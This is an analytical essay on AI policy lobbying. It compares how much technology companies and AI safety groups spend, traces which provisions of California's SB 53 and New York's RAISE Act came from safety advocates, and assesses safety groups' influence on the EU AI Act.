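The companies' totals cover everything they lobby on, from tax to antitrust, and the reports do not divide the money by subject. *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier's essay on what lobbying disclosures reveal about AI policy, gives the example of a $60,000 payment from Microsoft to the lobbying firm West Front Strategies in late 2024. The firm's three lobbyists worked on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust, patents and the law that shields websites from liability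 for what users post. The amount spent on AI might have been $50,000 or $2,000.

Keyword searches do not solve the problem. "Safety" can mean protecting children online or keeping control of advanced AI, and cainhillier found that nearly all earlier filings on federal preemption concerned banks and other financial institutions. Safety groups' reports can also mix different issues. Allegiance Strategies' 2025 report lists the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill on sexual deepfakes alongside bills on AI risk. Most of the bills it lists are from the previous Congress and had already died, so the firm probably copied the list from earlier reports.

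Filers report estimates rounded to the nearest $10,000. Rounding hardly matters for Meta, but a reported $30,000 could be anything from $25,000 to $35,000. Filers can also choose among three accounting methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation used the disclosure law's definition, which covers only federal lobbying. Companies may instead use the tax code's definition, which can include some state lobbying and appeals to the public.

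Federal lobbying reports miss most lobbying in the states, which have taken the lead on AI safety, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026). They also miss most spending on public relations, advertising and grants to think tanks. Both sides spend money in these ways, so better disclosure would raise both totals, but it is unclear which would rise by the larger proportion. Companies can pay trade associations to make their case, for example, and much of what charities do falls outside the legal definition of lobbying.

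Counting lobbyists instead of dollars introduces other problems. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists between them in early 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Thirty worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, 26% of all federal lobbyists, but many of them also lobbied on other subjects.

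A headcount counts a full-time employee the same as an outside lobbyist with a dozen clients. Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $230,000 in a quarter with two named lobbyists, while Microsoft's $60,000 contract involved three. Microsoft's contract was the bigger effort by headcount, although the safety group spent nearly four times as much.

Some lobbyists have worked for both the technology industry and safety groups. In 2024, several people at one firm represented OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the same time. This is not necessarily a conflict of interest, since the two clients may have wanted different things on different bills.

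Headcounts are still useful for judging how closely an industry can watch Congress. These companies have around 300 people following legislation, so a safety bill has almost no chance of advancing far before one of them notices it.

### How the counting rule changes the ratio

The table compares several industry totals for 2025 with the popular $310,000 and with the rough $2 million estimate for all safety groups.

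| What counts as industry spending | Amount | Ratio to $310,000 | Ratio to $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electronics and internet companies, every subject | $419 million | 1,350 to 1 | 210 to 1 |
| Fees to outside firms for AI-related work, all clients | $130 million | 420 to 1 | 65 to 1 |
| Eleven big technology companies, every subject | $105 million | 340 to 1 | 53 to 1 |
| Seven companies active in AI, every subject | $77 million | 250 to 1 | 39 to 1 |
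| The same seven, if half their lobbying concerned AI | $39 million | 125 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, every subject | $5.6 million | 18 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* (2025) gives the largest total, $314 million for the first three quarters of 2025, which the table scales up to a full year. That total includes spending by companies that sell electronics and may have no view on AI safety, so it is weak evidence about the politics of AI.

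An AI-specific total should be the fairest comparison. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, which is oddly more than the 11 companies spent on lobbying on all subjects. The figure covers only outside firms' income, not what companies spend on their own lobbying staff (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). Since firms do not divide their fees by subject, the total presumably includes a lot of work on other matters for clients who mentioned AI.

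The $130 million also covers everyone with an interest in AI, including opponents of the AI companies. Music industry groups paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government, and musicians oppose AI developers in the dispute over copyright. The total may also include the safety groups' own payments to outside firms. Dividing it by the safety groups' spending therefore compares them with a mix of allies, opponents and many people unfamiliar with them.

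*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports $53 million of AI-related lobbying revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. That implies $39 million in early 2025, more than the $37.2 million Bloomberg Government described as a record at the end of that year. The two analyses must have used different rules, so their figures shouldn't be combined into one trend.

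Comparing safety groups with only OpenAI and Anthropic excludes most unrelated lobbying, because AI is those companies' whole business. But it also excludes Google and Meta, which train frontier models too and have far more lobbyists. The resulting ratio of 3 to 1 therefore understates the lobbying that safety groups face, while 210 to 1 overstates it. For a debate about rules on frontier models, the most informative range is probably between 10 to 1 and 40 to 1. The ratio is 10 to 1 if about a quarter of the seven companies' lobbying concerned AI, and 40 to 1 if all of it did.

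### Where Anthropic belongs

All these ratios count Anthropic as industry, which is debatable. Anthropic is a frontier developer with a commercial interest in how governments treat AI. Both Anthropic and OpenAI told Congress that they had lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, among other subjects. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election spending rules, labels both companies "Big AI" because they profit from the technology and spend money to influence how governments regulate it.

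But Anthropic also counts as a safety advocate, because it lobbies for AI safety standards and funds advocacy by others. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. OpenAI and Google had also pushed for a moratorium on state AI laws, and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

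Which side Anthropic's lobbying counts toward matters a lot because the safety side's total is small. Counting Anthropic's $3.1 million as safety spending raises that total from $2 million to $5.1 million, and the ratio in the seven-company comparison falls from 39 to 1 to about 15 to 1. In the comparison with only OpenAI and Anthropic, the safety side would outspend OpenAI by two to one. Neither result makes much sense, since some of the $3.1 million went on subjects that safety groups do not care about.

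It is better to report Anthropic on a separate line and note which side it took on each bill than to sort it by motive, because its commercial interests and its stated concerns about safety often favor the same policies. Stricter rules, for example, might burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic and also reduce the risks it warns about. Anthropic sided with the safety groups on the moratorium and is probably closer to OpenAI on copyright.

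Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's gift alone is ten times the $2 million estimate for safety groups' annual lobbying, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

### What the ratio implies about influence

The companies have a large advantage in capacity. They can follow every relevant bill, hire former staff of the committees that matter and keep lobbying through years when nothing happens. A safety group with two or three lobbyists has to choose a few bills and may choose the wrong ones. The companies have this advantage under nearly all the counting rules, and correcting the $310,000 figure to $2 million does not change that.

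The ratio is a poor guide to which side wins. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (Minkin, 2025) reports that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, yet Congress still removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the bill that contained it. The companies may have had other priorities, or their spending may have brought the moratorium closer to passing. Baumgartner and colleagues' study cannot settle the matter, because few of the fights it covered were so lopsided.

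The industry spent much of its lobbying money on things other than opposing safety rules. The number of lobbyists who listed data centres in their reports rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025, according to a Public Citizen analysis cited by Sludge. Lobbying for faster grid connections, for example, adds to the industry total but doesn't make a safety bill less likely to pass.

Lobbying is also only one kind of political spending, and the imbalance is not the same in every kind. In the 2026 elections, AI safety super PACs and their populist allies outspent pro-industry super PACs by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

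A donor cannot tell from the lobbying ratio whether another dollar would help. If safety groups doubled their spending to $4 million, the seven companies would outspend them 19 to 1 instead of 39 to 1, whether the extra money changed five bills or none. The gap could mean that the next safety lobbyist would be unusually valuable, because few others are making the same case to legislators. It could also mean that the companies would easily match any increase. A donor would have to look at what happened to particular bills to find out which is true.

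## Which parts of California's and New York's AI laws came from safety advocates?

Safety advocates can fairly claim to have helped add requirements to both laws that companies publish safety plans and report incidents to the state, and whistleblower protections to California's. The final laws leave out the strictest parts of the advocates' earlier proposals, including independent audits and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Industry had more influence over which companies the laws cover and how large the fines can be.

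California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law that December. New York replaced the whole text of its law in March 2026. Both laws require the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

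### The vetoed bill behind both laws

Much of the text originated in SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose or champion it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The first two are safety advocates, while the third works mainly on economic policy.

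SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety plan. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, created a state board to oversee developers and let the attorney general seek damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened an expert working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to recommend how the state should regulate frontier models.

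Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, had the same sponsors, except that the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53*, lists the three groups as the bill's "source". At first the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37–0. Wiener added safety plans and incident reports in July 2025, three weeks after the working group's final report. In late August he was negotiating with technology industry opponents, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). He narrowed the bill in September.

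Two analyses that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators record most of these changes: *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a July hearing, and another from September.

In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace it with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it in 2026.

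| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes, "in detail" |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
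| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Financial test for full duties | Model cost over $100 million to train | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training | Revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

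### Published safety plans

SB 1047 called the plan a "safety and security protocol". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March, used the same name and defined it with the phrase "documented technical and organizational protocols". Wiener's July text for SB 53 used the same name and phrase. Both final laws replace the name with "frontier AI framework" but keep the phrase. The requirement therefore almost certainly reached both states through SB 1047, which safety groups sponsored.

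The idea is older and came at least partly from companies. Anthropic published such a plan in 2023, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul other developers promised to write their own. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said SB 53 codified such voluntary commitments. In an August letter to legislators, Encode AI (2025) and the other sponsors called the bill's requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing.

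The advocates added a legal duty to publish a plan and follow it. A large developer that fails to do either now risks a fine. The duty has some value even if every company has a plan today, because a company can abandon a voluntary plan when competition gets harder. Anthropic made this argument when it endorsed SB 53.

Lobbyists also fought over how much a plan must reveal, and this fight can be followed down to single words, which is unusual. The July version of SB 53 required developers to describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail". The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected, comparing the requirement to making a bank publish the location of its security cameras. By September, a developer only had to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York's legislators then got Hochul to accept "in detail", and "handles" instead of "approaches".

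In July, committee staff also added a requirement that developers state their capability thresholds in the plans, meaning the test results at which they consider a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The staff had noticed that Google and OpenAI already used such thresholds in their safety documents, which the working group had quoted.

Safety advocates thus contributed a lot to the duty to publish and follow a plan, but much less to what the plans contain.

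### Incident reporting

The text of the RAISE Act gives the best evidence that New York borrowed from SB 1047. According to Inside Global Tech, SB 1047's list of safety incidents included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy). The RAISE Act listed the same six items in the same order. Both bills also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

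SB 53 set a longer deadline of 15 days for reporting incidents. The working group had recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing members of the public to report them too, and SB 53 does both. The 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives in danger came from the Assembly committee, whose staff pointed out that New York's bill was stricter than California's.

Hochul's proposal would have given New York the 15-day deadline too. Gounardes and Bores restored the 72-hour deadline, counted from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. This is better counterfactual evidence than most laws offer, because Hochul's proposal shows roughly what the law would have been if the legislators had given in. But it is evidence of the legislators' influence, and City & State's account does not mention any outside group's part in the negotiations.

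The victory is also smaller than it looks, because both laws require developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, counted the theft of weights as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition. California's July text would have required developers to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone, but Wiener narrowed the definition in September to address opponents' concerns.

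Safety advocates deserve moderate credit for the reporting systems, since California would probably have adopted one anyway on the working group's recommendation. They deserve more credit for New York's 72-hour deadline, which they influenced through SB 1047, but the two legislators who defended the deadline deserve even more.

### Whistleblower protection

The advocates' best claim is to the whistleblower protections. These were in SB 1047, and SB 53 contained them before the working group published its final report. The sponsors supported them, and no opposition reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in time. The working group later supported the idea, noting that an employee may see something dangerous that breaks company policy but not the law. Existing California law mainly protects employees who report legal violations.

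California's legislators could easily have dropped the whistleblower provision, as New York's did. Gounardes's March bill protected employees and contractors who reported a serious risk, but the version that passed in June did not. California's legislators kept their provision even though the trade groups argued that one industry should not have special whistleblower rules.

The trade groups succeeded in narrowing SB 53's whistleblower protections. In July, the bill covered anyone who performed services for a large developer, including contractors and unpaid advisers. The trade groups asked Wiener to remove contractors, and by September the bill no longer covered them. The final law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect an outside tester who finds that a model can help build a weapon, or an engineer on another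 team who happens to see the results.

### Which companies the laws cover

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 1047 used that number, but President Biden's executive order on AI had already used it in October 2023. Because the order was prominent and came first, the match between the bills is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

The revenue test has a clearer history, which does not trace back to safety groups. In July, the Assembly committee limited SB 53 to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, and its staff cited a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. In September, Wiener raised the figure to $500 million. The committee lists this among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, although the trade groups had objected to judging developers by size at all. None of the groups whose letters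 the committee quoted asked for $500 million, so anyone who did probably asked in private.

The revenue test also went against the working group's advice. The experts had cautioned against judging developers by size because small companies can build powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Gounardes and Bores had a similar worry, that an AI start-up can raise billions from investors while earning almost nothing. They wanted to keep the RAISE Act's test, which depended on how much a company had spent on computing power, but Hochul's version prevailed.

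Developers below the $500 million threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but they do not have to publish a safety plan. The fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

Advocates also lost a provision for keeping the definitions current. The July bill would have let California's attorney general change which developers the bill covered. The sponsors said this followed the working group's advice, but the trade groups said it gave the attorney general too much power. The final law instead has the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature every year. Advocates had little influence on the scope of either law.

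### Fines

SB 1047 would have fined developers up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first offence, and up to 30% for later ones, if the model caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The RAISE Act started with limits of 5% and 15%, but by June it had fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. Hochul's deal cut these by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

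SB 53's final version lowered the maximum fine for the worst violations but raised it for minor ones. The committee's summary lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million limit in the July amendments applied only to a developer that had knowingly put people in danger more than once. An unintentional violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, carried a maximum of $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The final law has a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and no grace period. The maximum for minor violations therefore rose a hundredfold, and the trade groups complained about this increase in September.

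A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can be fined. Safety advocates can claim some credit for the fact that the laws include fines, but hardly any for how large the fines are.

### Audits and limits on releasing models

All three bills included independent audits at some point, but neither final law requires them. The Assembly privacy committee added audits to SB 1047 in 2024 and to SB 53 in July 2025, so its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and her staff were at least as responsible for them as the sponsors were. The working group had called outside assessment of risk essential. The committee set a start date of 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, but Wiener dropped the requirement in September.

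Gounardes's bill lost its audit requirement and whistleblower protection before New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. The July analysis also argued for audits, on the mistaken ground that the legislature had just passed them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, wrongly treats both provisions as removed by the 2026 amendments. Anyone who used Cooley's summary to measure Hochul's influence would attribute both cuts to her, though they happened six months before she signed the bill.

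The remaining requirement is that large developers state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. In July, the trade groups had suggested something close to this, a high-level summary of evaluations and any third-party involvement.

The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk got further. California's legislature passed it in SB 1047 and New York's passed it in the RAISE Act, but neither governor accepted it. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The July version of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they could, and the final law requires neither.

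Advocates did not change the final texts on these points. Their proposals may have helped in negotiations by giving the sponsors something to concede, such as audits, but there is no sign that the sponsors planned this.

### Would similar laws have passed without the advocates?

SB 53's supporters gave most of the credit to the working group. In the August letter, Encode AI and 33 other signatories called its report the foundation of the bill. Lobbyists usually exaggerate their own role, but the signatories had good reason to present the bill as the idea of the governor's experts, because he had commissioned the report and they needed his signature.

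The texts only partly support the claims about the working group's influence. The group seems to be the source of the public's right to report incidents and some of the rules on models that companies use internally. But whistleblower protection was in SB 53 before the group's final report, the safety plan came from SB 1047, and the revenue test contradicted the report. Newsom also convened the group because he had vetoed SB 1047, so some of its influence is indirectly due to the groups that sponsored that bill.

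Companies' existing practices made the laws cheap to comply with but don't explain why they passed. A company that already publishes its safety plan has no need for a law requiring it to, unless it wants to bind its competitors. Anthropic said it wanted a level playing field, and it was the only frontier developer on SB 53's list of supporters.

The rest of the industry helped make the law milder. The September analysis lists 13 ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill, and the trade groups' July letter had asked for at least six of them. For example, the letter suggested excluding publicly available information, federal operations and harms to which a model did not materially contribute, and the final definition of catastrophic risk has an exclusion for each. New York copied all three, so lobbying on California's bill also helped shape New York's law. The trade groups thanked Wiener for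 the changes but still opposed the bill unless he made more. The bill passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the legislators would have done the same without outside help. Wiener introduced a new bill within months of a veto. Gounardes and Bores won provisions that were in neither SB 53 nor their own original bill, such as a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Developers must also register with the office and pay its costs. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Bores, who was running for Congress by then, also had reason to present the deal as a win. Legislators this committed might have found other people to draft and defend their bills.

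Few legislators keep returning to a technical subject unless outside groups supply bill text, witnesses and allies. The sponsors did this in California, where Encode and Economic Security California Action testified beside Wiener. Without safety groups, California would probably have had no SB 1047, and therefore no veto, working group or SB 53 in 2025. It might still have passed a disclosure law a few years later, as more companies published safety plans and more states took an interest. If so, the advocates' work added a few years of disclosure and whistleblower protection in California, plus whatever other states copied.

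New York is harder to judge because California's law affected it in two ways. SB 53 gave Hochul a tested compromise to sign, and without it she might have vetoed the RAISE Act, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also describes companies pressing for changes, and SB 53 gave them and Hochul a weaker text to replace the bill both houses had already passed. Without the advocates' success in California, New York might have had no law, or it might have had one that kept the ban on unsafe releases and fines ten times as large.

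## What did safety groups add to the European Union's AI Act?

Safety groups probably helped bring general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act in 2022, months before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. The case that they influenced the special rules for the most powerful models, which negotiators wrote a year after ChatGPT came out, is weaker. They also failed to get the Act to require outside checks before release.

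The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt their own version, and the three institutions then negotiate a final text in meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and the country holding it writes the Council's drafts.

The Commission's April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their purpose. It banned a few uses and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. Models that can do many tasks did not fit this scheme, and the draft contained almost nothing about them. The 2024 law has a chapter on these models. Developers must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models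 from theft.

### Proposals made before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works to prevent catastrophes such as human extinction, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. That August it published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, which asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses, according to a student's *Literature note on Future of Life*.

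Six days later, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) urged the Commission to work out how to regulate high-risk uses of general-purpose systems "now", before these systems became dominant. The researchers, most of them at Cambridge, also suggested red-teaming (having testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), a European database of AI safety incidents and a public record of the computing power used to train each high-risk system.

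In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed an Article 52a that excluded general-purpose systems from the law unless someone used them in a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). In March 2022, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told a parliamentary hearing that these systems should have to meet the draft's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*).

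On 13 May 2022 the French presidency deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c, which put duties on the developers of general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022)). The duties included the three standards Tegmark had named. FLI reported this under the heading "France backs major FLI position" and said it had pressed for the change since the first draft (Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*).

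The dates fit the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) claim, but the wording is weaker evidence than it looks. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed new Articles 4a, 4b and 4c, the same numbers that France used. However, the paper also said that the French presidency was already considering moving the provision to 4a. FLI took most of its definition of general-purpose AI from the Slovenian text it wanted to replace, so the shared wording there came from the Council.

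Other groups wanted the same change for different reasons, so a French official could have supported it without worrying about catastrophic risk. FLI's paper relied on an argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that exempting developers would leave small European businesses responsible for making American models comply. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, had already suggested a version of FLI's proposal to cover these systems. Mozilla (2022) raised the same concern about small businesses days before ChatGPT's release. In October 2022, ten civil society groups, including the digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties on developers in a letter that FLI published (Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022)).

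Still, FLI seems to have been unusually effective for a team of three. Politico's November 2022 profile of the group, which NEWS.am summarised, described Google and Microsoft as losing arguments to FLI. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner called FLI pragmatic and praised its legal and technical expertise. His opinion is stronger evidence than FLI's own newsletter, although it does not show that FLI changed the French text.

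The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. It kept general-purpose AI in the law but left the Commission to set the detailed duties later. Earlier Czech drafts already contained this provision (Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*), so ChatGPT's release cannot explain why the Council included these systems. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) treats the delay in setting the duties as a victory for technology companies. Microsoft had told the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI (Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*).

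### The final negotiations

In March 2023, the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The Parliament's June position instead created separate duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. In July, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) cited AI pioneers' warnings about advanced systems as a further reason for a strong Act.

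The strongest version came that October, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It described a top tier of "very capable" models, identified partly by the computing power used to train them. Outside testers approved by a new AI Office would attack each model before release, and independent auditors would check compliance afterwards. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). It also warned that developers were racing to build models whose dangers they acknowledged.

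France, Germany and Italy then reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. On 28 November the presidency circulated a new text with "only very limited obligations", which companies could meet by following codes of practice (Council of the EU (2023)). It dropped the approved testers and independent auditors. Under the new text, models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations were presumed to have the most advanced capabilities. President Biden's executive order had used the same number a month earlier.

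By 6 December, the number was 10^25 and the text again included adversarial testing, but developers could do it themselves (*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023)). A recital, which is explanatory and not binding, listed loss of human control and self-replicating models among the risks. It attributed the list to international work on AI, so it does not show which group, if any, got those risks included.

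The table uses the dates above to separate proposals that ChatGPT cannot have prompted from those it might have.

| Proposal | On paper by | Before ChatGPT? | In the 2024 law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose AI developers | May 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing foreseeable misuse | August 2021 | Yes | Partly |
| Red-teaming | August 2021, for high-risk systems | Yes | For models with systemic risk |
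| Cybersecurity duties for general-purpose AI | March 2022 | Yes | For models with systemic risk |
| Outside assessment before release | May 2022 | Yes | No |
| A top tier for the most capable models | October 2023 | No | Yes |
| Compute threshold | October 2023 | No | Yes |
| Codes of practice for general-purpose AI | October 2023 | No | Yes |
| Exemption for most open models | November 2023 | No | Yes |

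Safety groups had thus put most of the individual duties in writing before ChatGPT's release. An exception was incident reporting, which the Commission's own draft already required for high-risk systems. The decision to concentrate the duties on a few very capable models came later. Without ChatGPT, the law might have contained only the Council's vague 2022 version.

### How much of its list did FLI get?

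The demands in FLI's May 2022 paper are specific enough to score by preference attainment. The next table gives each demand one point if the law met it, half a point if the law partly met it, and zero otherwise.

| FLI's demand in May 2022 | Models with systemic risk | Other general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Make the developer responsible | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Partly | No |
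| Other high-risk requirements, as far as possible | Partly | Partly |
| Assess foreseeable misuse | Partly | No |
| Give safety information to users further down the chain | Yes | Yes |
| Reassess regularly for new risks | Partly | No |
| Register in a public database | Partly | No |
| Outside assessment before release | No | No |
| Score | 56% | 31% |

These scores weight every demand equally. If outside assessment mattered as much to FLI as the other seven demands combined, the score for models with systemic risk would fall from 56% to 32%. Most open models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose a systemic risk, so the scores in the second column are too high for them.

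The compute threshold is harder to score because FLI did not ask for one in its 2022 paper. It wanted rules for all general-purpose systems, so any threshold was a concession. Once the negotiators had chosen to use one, a lower threshold would cover more models. Hacker (2023), in a statement on the deal, argued that even models trained with 10^24 operations were too risky to leave to self-regulation. On a scale from 0% at the November draft's 10^26 to 100% at Hacker's 10^24, the final 10^25 scores 50% if each tenfold step counts equally and 91% if one counts the operations themselves. Neither figure shows who got the threshold lowered, and Hacker's statement came after the deal, so it cannot have affected the threshold.

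When the Parliament approved the Act in 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2024) celebrated the result of "years of dedication and hard work". FLI can reasonably claim to have contributed to the inclusion of general-purpose AI, but the drafts do not show that it was responsible for the threshold.

### What companies and governments won

Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with companies or trade associations and 12 with civil society groups, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Meetings with members of the Parliament were somewhat more balanced, with industry accounting for 185 of the 277 reported. These counts show who had access, but they are weak evidence of what anyone gained from it.

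The position papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through freedom of information requests are better evidence, because they can be compared with the law. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models, and the final Act does not require independent experts to evaluate models. Microsoft also asked for rules on only the most capable models, and got most of what it wanted, since other models face much lighter duties. But Google failed to stop the Act from setting a top tier for the most capable models. Google, Microsoft and Meta also failed to remove developers' duty to disclose information about copyrighted training data, which survived as a requirement to publish a summary of the data they used.

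Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in November 2023 that the companies had largely prevented the rules needed on foundation models. This somewhat overstates the companies' success, because the last round of negotiations later restored adversarial testing and lowered the threshold.

France had its own industry to protect. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the start-up Mistral AI, argued that the Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). The final law exempts open models from most duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The three governments also got codes of practice as a way to comply, but the binding duties remained.

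Academic research has not settled how much influence each side had. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) studies what companies and other groups wanted from the Act, not what they changed. Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used text-comparison software to measure groups' influence through the Commission's public consultation, but finished before the final negotiations. Fenner (2026), in *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, finds that digital rights groups and newer groups focused on existential risk competed to define which dangers the Act should address. Both kinds of group endorsed duties on developers in 2022, but crediting them as one movement would hide this disagreement.

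### The code of practice and the 2026 delays

The Act left much of the detail about systemic risk to a code of practice. The Commission missed its 2 May 2025 deadline for the code, after the US government sent a letter criticising the draft (Haeck, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that companies succeeded in weakening the code, and quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

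The final code came out in July 2025 and restored part of what safety groups had lost in 2023. With some exceptions, companies that sign it must let independent evaluators test their models that pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

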